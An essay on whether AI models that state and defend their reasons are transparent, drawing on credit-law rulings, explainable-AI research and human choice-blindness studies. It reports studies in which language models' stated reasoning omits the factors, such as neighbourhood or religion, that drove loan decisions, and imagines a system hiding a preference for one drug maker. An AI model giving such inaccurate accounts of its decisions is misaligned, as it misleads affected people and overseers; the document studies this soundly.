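# Whether a system that states and defends its reasons is thereby transparent

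## What would it take for a system's reasoning to be transparent?

In artificial intelligence, transparency is the degree to which people can find out how a system reaches its outputs. Many older systems produced only a score or a label, and researchers had to build separate tools to explain it. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produce text, so a user can ask one why it gave an answer. It will generate reasons, and a defence of them if the user disputes them. It is harder to judge what these reasons are worth, partly because people easily confuse whether the reasons are good with whether they are the ones that produced the answer.

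Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide mortgage applications. A woman who earns $58,000 a year applies, and the model outputs a refusal on the grounds that the monthly payment of $2,100 would take about 43% of her income. She objects that she already pays $2,050 a month in rent. The model's reply is that a tenant can leave at short notice and doesn't pay for roof repairs. She points to her nine years with the same employer, and the reply is that steady work makes her income reliable but no larger. Each reply is relevant to her objection, and a human loan officer might well have given the same ones.

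The applicant still doesn't know whether income decided the outcome. If it did, a raise or a cheaper house will help. If something else did, she may spend two years earning the raise and be refused again. A real customer in Austria, called CK in the court papers, had a similar problem. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Yet the data that the agency disclosed to her indicated very good credit, as heise online reported in *ECJ*. An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what CK would need, beyond the agency's account itself, to check that account. The Court of Justice of the European Union records the list in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It includes the formula, the value that CK received on each factor, and the scores that the same rule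 had produced in the six months before and after hers.

According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be suitable, but giving her only an algorithm would not be enough. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the agency must also explain any difference between the result she received and the result of the actual profiling.

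In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons in a lender's refusal notice to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But if a scoring system marked her down for the age of her car, the notice must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with credit. A sensible reason breaks the rule if it played no part in the decision. So a lender that copies the model's sentence about income into its letter is making a factual claim about the model, and the model's fluent defense of that sentence is little evidence for the claim.

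An auditor would compare decisions to find a factor that no letter mentions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this with 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had denied. They gave each application to four small open models twice, changing only the two fields that describe the neighbourhood: its income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of its population. Three of the four models denied the version from the minority neighbourhood significantly more often, by as much as 20.6 percentage points in one group. The stated reasons also changed. One model, adapted for finance, was given no credit history in the prompt, yet it cited credit history for 52.6% of the denied applications when they came from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and for 45.9% of the same applications when they came from white ones.

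These models had seven or eight billion parameters, fewer than a lender would probably use, and the sparse applications may have made them rely on the neighbourhood more than they would have with a full file. Still, nobody could have found the pattern by reading a single refusal. American auditors now have another reason to care what causes such a pattern. According to Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*, the CFPB issued a final rule in April 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls harder on one group. The rule narrows that route to liability, so the grounds of the decision itself presumably matter more.

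### How a language model produces its reasons

Software splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are mostly words and parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic, in which each unit combines values from the previous layer using weights set during training. The values computed along the way are the model's internal activity, or activations. The final output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary that it will come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. This process produces the word "refused" in a decision, as well as "because" and "income" in the reason given for it.

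Anyone with access to the machine can record all of these numbers without learning what they mean. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a mortgage applicant named Lucie whose bank shows her everything about the neural network that gave her a credit score of 550. She sees about 100,000 numbers go in and pass through ten layers of 128 units. She asks what the output of one unit in the middle, a number beginning with 13,483, means for her creditworthiness, and the bank can't tell her. Lucie's network is tiny compared with a current language model. The difficulty of interpreting these numbers makes a system that gives its reasons in English appealing.

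But the model generates its explanation token by token, as it did the refusal, and does not switch to a different mode when somebody asks "why?". Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that an explanation is simply another execution of the model, a string of next-token predictions fitted to the request. The explanation cannot reflect facts about how the first answer arose if those facts are not available to the model during the second run. In his view, asking for the answer and the explanation together makes no difference. He proposed that chat interfaces warn users about this limitation.

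The weak point in Sarkar's argument is its "if" premise. A model's later computation does draw on internal activity from the earlier text, so the model may have access to some of the relevant information. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn to describe some of their own computations from tens of thousands of examples, and that a model trained to explain itself generally does better than a different model trained to explain it. Sarkar's argument therefore shows that a model's explanations of itself need to be tested, since coming from the model doesn't guarantee that they're true, but it doesn't show that they're false.

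Stated reasons are whatever a system produces to support its answer, and they can come at three points. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its answer. Here, it might be a few lines working out that $2,100 is 43% of the applicant's monthly income. An after-the-fact explanation is one the model generates after the refusal. Replies to questions come later, when the applicant brings up her rent and her nine years of work.

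The order matters because each token depends only on the text before it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) expresses this in symbols. Let *x* be the application, *y* the decision, and *p*(*a* | *b*) the probability of *a* given *b*. When the model writes its reasoning *r* before deciding, it draws *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*) and then *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*). When it explains the decision afterwards, it draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*) and then the explanation *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). The reasoning can therefore change the decision, but the explanation comes too late to affect it. The replies to the applicant's objections have the refusal, the explanation and the objection as inputs, so they can agree with the earlier text whether or not it was accurate.

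Written reasoning can feed into a decision and still omit something that shaped it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model approved one version and rejected the other. Its written reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one case and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. It never cited religion as a factor. Across 2,500 applications, the approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for minority-religion applicants. When decisions differed within a pair, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a consideration. Users may also be unable to read the written reasoning, because some providers encrypt it or show only a summary, which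 can introduce its own omissions.

### Good reasons and operative reasons

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone in fact acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the government's motivating reason. But if ministers passed the tax because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, then reducing obesity was not their reason, or not their only one, even though it counts just as much in favour of the tax.

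A payment that takes 43% of someone's income may be a perfectly good reason to refuse her a mortgage, even if the model refused because of her neighbourhood. Conversely, a system might refuse her because of her neighbourhood and say so. The stated reason would then be the real one, but it would be a terrible reason, and she would have something to take to court. Calling anything a model's "motivating reason" stretches the term, because philosophers use it for a consideration that the agent sees as favouring the act, and it's unclear whether a language model sees anything in that sense. Only the causal part of the idea matters here, namely what in the application, or in the model's processing of it, made the difference to the answer.

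Research on explainable AI draws the same distinction between justification and explanation. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification gives reasons why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how the system made it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports definitions in which an explanation describes how the system arrived at its prediction, while a justification gives reasons to believe the prediction.

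The standard terms for language systems are faithfulness and plausibility. The usual reference is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which credits earlier work by Herman. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation of it, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

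Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's arguments apply to the mortgage example. People can't assess an explanation's faithfulness by judging whether it sounds sensible, since anyone who knew the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve people's decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, though the highlights reflect nothing about how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it makes more sense to ask how faithful it is and in which cases.

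A plausible reason is often a good one, but not always. A bad argument can persuade a tired reader, and the applicant may be wrong to find the point about the roof unconvincing. Anyone can investigate whether the reason is good by looking at mortgages and incomes, without opening up the model, but whether the model acted on that reason depends on the model itself. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) noticed a similar asymmetry for statements in general. Checking that a system is truthful means comparing its statements with the world, while checking that it is honest means comparing them with its beliefs. They preferred truthfulness as a standard partly because it avoids having to work out what it means for an AI system to believe something. Someone who wants to know why the model refused the mortgage can't avoid looking inside the system so easily.

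### Three claims about stated reasons

"Stated reasons make the system transparent" can mean at least three things, in rising order of strength, and the sections that follow test each of them:

1. Stated reasons let other people judge the decision.
2. Stated reasons carry some information about how the system made the decision.
3. Stated reasons show how the system made the decision.

The weakest claim can be checked without access to the model. The applicant can redo the division, and the lender can compare 43% with its own lending policy. Some philosophers hold that this is all anyone should ask of a decision-maker. But it requires reasons specific enough to dispute, and a system may instead give a reason such as "Other". In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, for Hispanic areas of New York, one model gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of denied applications in the minority-neighbourhood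 version and for 7.7% of the same applications in the white-neighbourhood version.

To establish the middle claim, a researcher would have to show that people who have read the stated reasons can work out what influenced the answer better than people who haven't. Reasons can pass this test and still often be wrong. They could be informative enough across thousands of applications to be of some use to an auditor, but still mislead an individual applicant about hers, which would help her very little.

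People usually mean the strongest claim when they call a system transparent, and the American and European rules on credit decisions each require part of it. If the claim holds for the mortgage, the applicant should be able to tell from the stated reason what would have changed the result. The model should approve her if her income is changed from $58,000 to $90,000 and everything else stays the same. If her income stays at $58,000, it should still refuse her for a house at the same price in a different neighbourhood.

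## Are good reasons enough, wherever they come from?

A doctor who can check every reason for a treatment may not much care how a computer arrived at the recommendation. In *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny argued in April 2025 that a system which supplies such reasons has a kind of transparency he called reasoning transparency, meaning it can explain in ordinary language the steps and considerations behind its output. He distinguished this from mechanistic transparency, which is insight into a system's architecture, training and internal processing. He compared mechanistic transparency to looking into someone's brain, and reasoning transparency to hearing the person talk through a decision, though he allowed that the talk might be partly after the fact.

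His example was AMIE, a Google research system that holds text conversations with patients and plans their care over several visits. One component talks to the patient. Another retrieves clinical guidelines, drafts four treatment plans and merges them into one, with citations for its recommendations. Clinicians can read both the plan and AMIE's analysis of the patient. For a suspected phaeochromocytoma, an adrenal gland tumour, AMIE cited two guidelines that a doctor can look up, one from NICE, the British body that issues clinical guidance, and one from the reference service BMJ Best Practice.

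Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases. Trained actors played each patient through three visits, once with AMIE and once with a physician, and specialists rated the results without knowing which was which. They judged that AMIE's treatments followed the guidelines in 89% of cases at the first visit and 93% at the third, compared with 75% and 81% for the physicians. They rated AMIE's treatments precise enough in at least 90% of cases at every visit, and the physicians' in at most 70%.

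Zohny also reported that reviewers chose AMIE's plan in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8% when asked which they would want for themselves or their family. But Palepu and colleagues describe these numbers as coming from separate ratings of each consultation. Specialists and patient actors used a five-point scale to rate qualities such as shared decision-making. For each of 51 combinations of quality, visit and type of rater, the researchers calculated how often each side had the higher rating. The median was 42% for AMIE and 8% for the physicians, with about half of the comparisons tied. These results favor AMIE, but less strongly than if reviewers had chosen it for themselves or their family.

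The design may also have helped AMIE on guidelines, because the researchers wrote each case around a pair of British guidelines and the physicians worked in Canada and India. Palepu and colleagues also note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do, so a lower score doesn't always mean a worse plan.

None of these ratings is evidence of how AMIE reached its plans. The specialists worked from the transcripts and questionnaires that AMIE and the physicians completed after each visit. They judged whether the plans were appropriate and whether the guidelines supported them, which are questions about normative reasons.

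Zohny wrote that AMIE's inner workings remain opaque and that some of its apparent deliberation may be tidy justification produced afterwards, since research by Anthropic suggested that reasoning models can rely on cues they don't acknowledge. He therefore thought the citations might deserve more weight than the apparent thinking. He also warned that guidelines can be wrong or miss unusual cases, that readers may mistake fluency for competence, and that actors aren't patients. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) has since reported on work with a Boston hospital, though that work concerned AMIE's diagnostic conversations.

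He credited thinking out loud with making models more accurate, citing a rate of invented facts of 0.7% with it and over 5% without it. But in the paper by Palepu and colleagues, those figures are the leaderboard scores of two successive Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they don't isolate the effect of thinking out loud.

After these concessions, reasoning transparency mostly means that a clinician can check a recommendation against a public standard. That is valuable, but "transparency" is a misleading name for it, because a clinician with the same guidelines could also check a plan given without reasons, though more slowly.

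### Trust without transparency

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people can trust some opaque models. They don't claim that opaque models become transparent.

Someone who asks why a system refused him a loan expects to hear its motivating reason, meaning what led it to refuse. Babic and colleagues think the usual tools for explaining opaque models can't supply one. LIME, a leading example, fits a simple formula that gives the same answer as the model for a single decision. The applicant might then be told that a higher income would have got him the loan. On their view this is a rationalisation, because the formula matches the model only locally, as a straight line can touch a curve at one point, and the next applicant would need a different formula.

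Babic and colleagues separate trust from understanding. People have trusted paracetamol for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and the institutions behind it. Understanding can also destroy trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open rule for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody would trust this rule, even though everybody could see how it works.

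Lastly, Babic and colleagues ask what the person affected is owed. Suppose a system places a man low in the queue for a kidney. To judge whether that is right, people need to consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how much longer he and the others in the queue could expect to live. These are normative reasons, and people can argue about them without examining the model's inner workings. Babic and colleagues conclude that if a model is reliable and people can justify its decisions in this way, people can trust it without being able to explain it.

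Babic and colleagues compare this with an American appeals court. The judges there usually accept the facts as the trial court found them, and ask whether the trial judge made a legal error and gave sound reasons. Even if they suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor sides too readily with the police, they still review the opinion as written. Babic and colleagues add that even the judge who made a decision may not know its real causes.

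In a footnote they allow an exception: evidence that the judge took a bribe would be relevant. On their view it's hard to see why, since a bribe doesn't make the reasons in the opinion any worse. Presumably it matters because the judge would have written an equally sound opinion for the other side if the other side had paid. Federal judges in the United States must also withdraw from cases in which they have a financial interest, however well they would have argued the result. An appeals court can ignore most motives partly because other rules like this one deal with the worst of them. A lender's model has no equivalent safeguard unless somebody investigates what drives its decisions.

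Babic and colleagues make a different claim from Zohny's, and in one way a safer one. If AMIE's written reasoning turned out to omit what produced its recommendations, that would count against calling AMIE transparent, but Babic and colleagues could accept the finding without changing their claim.

But this view requires the model to be reliable, and reliability is easier to establish for a painkiller than for a mortgage model. Trials of paracetamol recorded whether the pain went away, while a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Babic and colleagues also doubt that anyone should automate justification, because facts alone can't settle which ethical principle to prefer and they think people should make that choice. So when a language model writes a paragraph defending its refusal of a loan, the bank doesn't yet have a justification in their sense. Someone at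 the bank would have to examine the paragraph and take responsibility for it.

### Reasons for the person who decides

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) consider what such a person would need. They start from cases where nobody seems to blame. If a fully automatic system rejects a job applicant because she is a Black woman, its developers and the company using it may have had no way to foresee that. Giving a person the final decision may not be enough to solve this problem, because on a widely held view, people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. For example, someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour isn't directly responsible for the death.

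In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert ranks April among his top three applicants, but the company's system leaves her out without giving a reason. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected something Herbert missed, such as that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. If he drops her and the system was biased, he has discriminated against her without being able to know it.

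Herbert could use the system's reasons to find out where he disagrees with it. They might differ on a fact, such as how much relevant experience April has, or they might agree on the facts but treat them differently. Baum and colleagues imagine that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Herbert and the system both stop counting the degree in April's favour. The system also treats the bribe as a sign of poor integrity, while Herbert, who has few scruples, likes the idea of hiring someone from a rich and well-connected family. Once he sees how the system weighed the bribe, he can keep his own view or give it up, and he is responsible for the result either way.

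This explains why the person deciding must have good reasons, but Baum and colleagues also want the information that actually contributed to the recommendation, and they expressly rule out confabulations. Suppose the system rejected April because of her race and then produced the sentence about people leaving early. Herbert would find the sentence sensible and follow it, but he would know no more than before about what he was really doing. Baum and colleagues do accept simplified accounts, including some similar to LIME's, as long as the simpler version behaves enough like the system on similar cases.

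A defender of justification can reply that Herbert should check the sentence against the company's records. If people with April's qualifications do leave early, he has a good reason of his own, and the decision is his regardless of what went on in the system. This works when he can check and weigh the reason himself, as a reader can with a proof, which is just as good if a machine produced it. But the system is most useful to Herbert when it has found a pattern across more careers than he could review. He then relies on the system for how much weight to give the pattern, and he would want to know whether the pattern affected the recommendation.

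### What giving reasons does in law

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) take a more sceptical view in *The Case Against Explainability*. They ask why the law requires reasons at all, and find four purposes. People who must give reasons decide more slowly and carefully, and tend to avoid decisions they couldn't defend. The person affected can use the reasons to contest the decision. Giving reasons also respects both parties as autonomous people and makes the decision-maker's authority easier to accept.

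Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that machine explanations serve only the decision-maker's authority. An algorithm has no reputation to protect and no fear of reversal on appeal, so the duty to explain doesn't make it more careful. Explanation tools produce charts that give experts clues, but most applicants couldn't use them to contest a decision. A lender in dispute with an applicant also has an incentive to make the charts vague or misleading. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy, though they leave that question open.

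Language models are very good at making decisions look acceptable. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point to evidence that GPT-4, then a new model, could generate coherent explanations even for wrong answers. They also cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. On this account, requiring explanations may leave an applicant worse off by making her more likely to accept a bad decision.

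Some of this has dated. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mostly had in mind explanations that a separate tool produces after the prediction, whereas asking a language model to reason before it decides can change the result and perhaps improve it. Their complaint about unreadable charts also doesn't apply to a refusal in plain English. But their worry about authority has become more pressing, because plain English is more persuasive than a chart.

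A broader reply, which draws on Babic and colleagues, is that the duty to give reasons affects the institution using the model. They admit that a decision-maker can give a false justification, but doing so still commits it to a claim that other people can challenge. If a lender tells an applicant that 43% of income is too much, her lawyer can look for customers whom it approved at 45%. Babic and colleagues add that a public justification gives society a chance to reflect on the rule behind it. They also hold that a morally sensible answer can show respect for a patient who has been refused care, even if it gets him no further treatment. If so, reasons drafted by a machine could serve all these purposes, provided that people answer for them.

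That proviso is demanding, because somebody at the lender has to read the justification before it goes out and have the power to reverse the refusal. If the model writes the letter and nobody reads it, the applicant gets a persuasive text and little else. Babic and colleagues recognise this danger, and say that if the best defence of requiring justifications in some setting is that justifications placate people, the requirement may need rethinking.

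### Where a justification runs out

A justification can be enough to judge a single decision. Suppose the lender's published rule caps payments at 40% of income, and the applicant's would take 43%. The refusal is then correct under the rule, even if the model chose it at random.

The coin matters once there is a second applicant, because someone who knows only that the first refusal was justified can't predict what the model will do with the next file. Most lending decisions also leave more room for judgement than this one, because most files contain grounds for both refusal and approval. A model could refuse people because of their neighbourhood and then cite a true and relevant weakness from each file, such as a high payment for one applicant and a short employment record for another.

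Defenders of justification can ask auditors to compare the stated reasons across many applicants. That would expose a model that applies a 40% limit to some people and a 45% limit to others, but not one that cites a different genuine weakness each time, because its reasons would never contradict each other. Herbert could face the same problem even if he checks everything. If the system tells him that April's qualifications predict an early departure, but doesn't mention this for a white man with the same qualifications, he could act on a good reason in each case and still discriminate.

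Babic and colleagues would look at outcomes as well as reasons. In one of their examples, a hospital gives priority to the sickest flu patients and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still be sound if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital more often misses serious illness in Black patients. Investigators could find out which is true by checking how ill the patients really were, without examining how any model works, so the example doesn't refute the case for justification. But they would be looking for the cause of the refusals, and asking whether each refusal had a good reason wouldn't reveal it.

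Tom's place in the queue for a kidney raises the same difficulty. Babic and colleagues suggest that people may want race to play no part in deciding it, whatever the consequences. That is a condition on how the system reaches its decision, and good reasons for putting Tom fifty-seventh can't show that the system met it.

A hidden aim would be harder to detect than a bias against a known group. Palepu and colleagues observe that two physicians with the same patient and information may still make different decisions. Suppose a system like AMIE recommended one manufacturer's drugs whenever the guidelines allowed a choice. Each prescription would come with an accurate citation, and specialists rating the plans one at a time could find every one appropriate. Someone comparing thousands of prescriptions could discover the preference, but only if they thought to count them by manufacturer, and the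 stated reasons would give them no cause to do so.

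## Do people show more than this when they give reasons?

A human doctor could also favour one manufacturer's drugs without knowing it, and cite a sound guideline for every prescription. Few patients would ask her to prove that she was unbiased. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued that many critics of automated decisions therefore apply a double standard.

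Zerilli and colleagues were arguing against the demand to inspect a system's inner workings. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues replied that human decision-makers can't meet that standard either. A loan officer's decision may depend on whether he liked the look of the applicant in the first few seconds. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search the precedents for something to support it. Even when she lists the weight she gave each factor in sentencing, nobody can see how she arrived at the weights.

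People accept these reasons anyway, and Zerilli and colleagues think they are right to, because the reasons serve a practical purpose. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her friends would learn nothing they wanted to know from a list of her brain states. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give explanations at the same level, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. In one example, an insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues would probably accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Otherwise, they want the standard to depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides.

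Checking people more would also remove the double standard. It may be reasonable, though, to ask more of machines simply because they are easier to test. Agarwal and colleagues could show the same model two versions of a mortgage application, but a loan officer shown both would remember the first.

The insurance example also differs greatly from a language model defending itself. The driver's explanation is based on the system's behaviour, since it comes from varying her details and recording what the system does. A paragraph that a model generates about its own decision has no such basis until somebody tests it. Zerilli and colleagues therefore give less support to trusting a model's own explanation than their comparison with people might suggest.

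Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, made the link to behaviour an explicit requirement. He borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims. To predict a chess computer's move, you can assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, and expect one of the best legal moves. It doesn't matter whether the computer literally wants anything. Zerilli argued that such an explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, as long as it is brief and lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance.

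Zerilli's clearest case is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" leaves out the network's layers, but it is enough to dismiss the classification and to predict what will happen with a husky in the snow. Zerilli wanted deeper explanations where the brief one predicts badly, where the system malfunctions, or where it relies on a correlation nobody can make sense of.

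The most important requirement here is that an explanation predict what the system will do, and researchers have since measured how well language models' explanations meet it. But an explanation can predict well and still be wrong about the cause. Zerilli considers a model that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. A prisoner who wanted to know whether the model had his race as an input would get the wrong answer from that explanation.

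Zerilli also proposed that the predictions be at least as accurate as those people can make from human decision-makers' explanations, though he admitted that it might be impossible to measure how faithful those explanations are. He assumed that the system would give its reasons in good faith, because the risk-scoring tools he had in mind were too simple to deceive anyone. That assumption is unsafe for a language model, since developers train such models partly on which replies people prefer, and a model could learn to give reasons that people like to hear.

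### What people know about their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the best-known evidence against human self-knowledge. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

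Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices by looking for a plausible cause, much as they would explain a stranger's, rather than by remembering how they chose. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their judgements. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgements.

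For judgements of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the details, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. So even when the readers were right, they showed no sign of knowing more than an outsider could guess. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. That would be a good standard for language models too. Anyone could guess that a lender's model refused an applicant because of her high monthly payment, so that explanation from the model is weak evidence of self-knowledge even if it's true.

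Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they predicted which details would matter no better than their subjects did. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They may also have been right that something else mattered more to them. The correlations in the job study compare group averages across only five details, so they can't show whether an individual reader knew her own mind better than a stranger did. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the original statistical tests were inappropriate and that the readers did have some access to their own mental processes.

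A more recent objection, from *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), is that people who cite the stockings study as evidence against introspection confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings and settling on one pair without knowing what made that pair seem better. This may answer the case against introspection, but it wouldn't help a mortgage applicant much, because she wants to know what caused her result, and the shoppers were wrong about what caused their choices.

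People do better in newer experiments. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants chose between options that differed in several attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted participants' actual choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified their overall method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights.

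Parents choosing between schools did worse. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) found that the importance parents said they gave to each feature of a school correlated only 0.39 on average with the weight their choices revealed. Yet when stated weights were used to predict 2,828 choices, the predictions differed from those based on revealed weights in only about 16% of cases. The two comparisons measured stated importance in different ways, but together they suggest that a fairly inaccurate account of someone's reasons can still predict most of what they do. This is a difficulty for Zerilli's standard, which would accept such an account.

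People seem to report fairly well on considerations they knowingly weighed, but badly on influences they wouldn't think of as reasons. If so, a loan officer could probably say whether income or length of employment mattered more to him, but he would be unreliable on whether the applicant's address had mattered at all.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group was wrong about its reasons, but not which of its members were. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to identify individuals who were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the participant the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen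 it.

Participants noticed 13% of the 354 switches at once, and no more than 26% when counting those they identified under later questioning. They were no better at noticing switches between faces that looked quite different. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a switch.

Most participants explained the switched choice as if they had made it. Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had switched found the explanations for switched faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might, when shown a dark-haired one, say he liked her dark hair. Others cited a feature of the face they had originally picked, so the original choice sometimes still influenced the explanation.

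An observer therefore can't tell from the detail or confidence of a defence whether the speaker actually made the choice being defended. This doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons. Johansson and colleagues raised that possibility because the two sets of explanations were so alike, but they might also be alike because people were honestly describing what they found attractive in whichever face was in front of them.

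The effect extends beyond trivial preferences to moral and political opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey of moral opinions. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered answers about political issues, and participants noticed at most 22% of the changes.

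Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found more resistance to altered answers in Argentina. People were less confident about the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, and they kept their voting intentions, whereas some Swedish voters had changed theirs. So people may keep some information about their real view that they can't put into words. Researchers have since tried similar switches on language models and on people who rate AI text.

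### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepted that people often misidentify their reasons, and asked what they do afterwards. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant and says it was for lack of experience. If she soon defends a decision that is at odds with this, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent. They won't conclude that inexperience is only sometimes her reason for rejecting people.

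Peters takes this as a sign that stating a reason is partly a commitment. People describe their own minds and then make themselves fit the description because others hold them to it, an effect philosophers call mindshaping. Even if experience had nothing to do with the first rejection, the manager now has an incentive to give it weight in the next. Her explanation becomes a more accurate guide to her later decisions, and her colleagues can plan around it.

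The choice-blindness research gives Peters some support. In follow-up studies, participants who saw the same pairs again tended to choose the face they had mistakenly defended. In another study he cites, people who accepted altered versions of their political opinions often still held the altered opinions a week later, especially if they had argued for them.

The explanation tools Peters had in mind, such as LIME, work differently because they cannot change the system they describe. Suppose a risk-scoring system relies on ethnicity, but the tool attributes the scores to age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices the error. A parole officer who mistakenly gave age as his reason, however, might begin to use age in his decisions.

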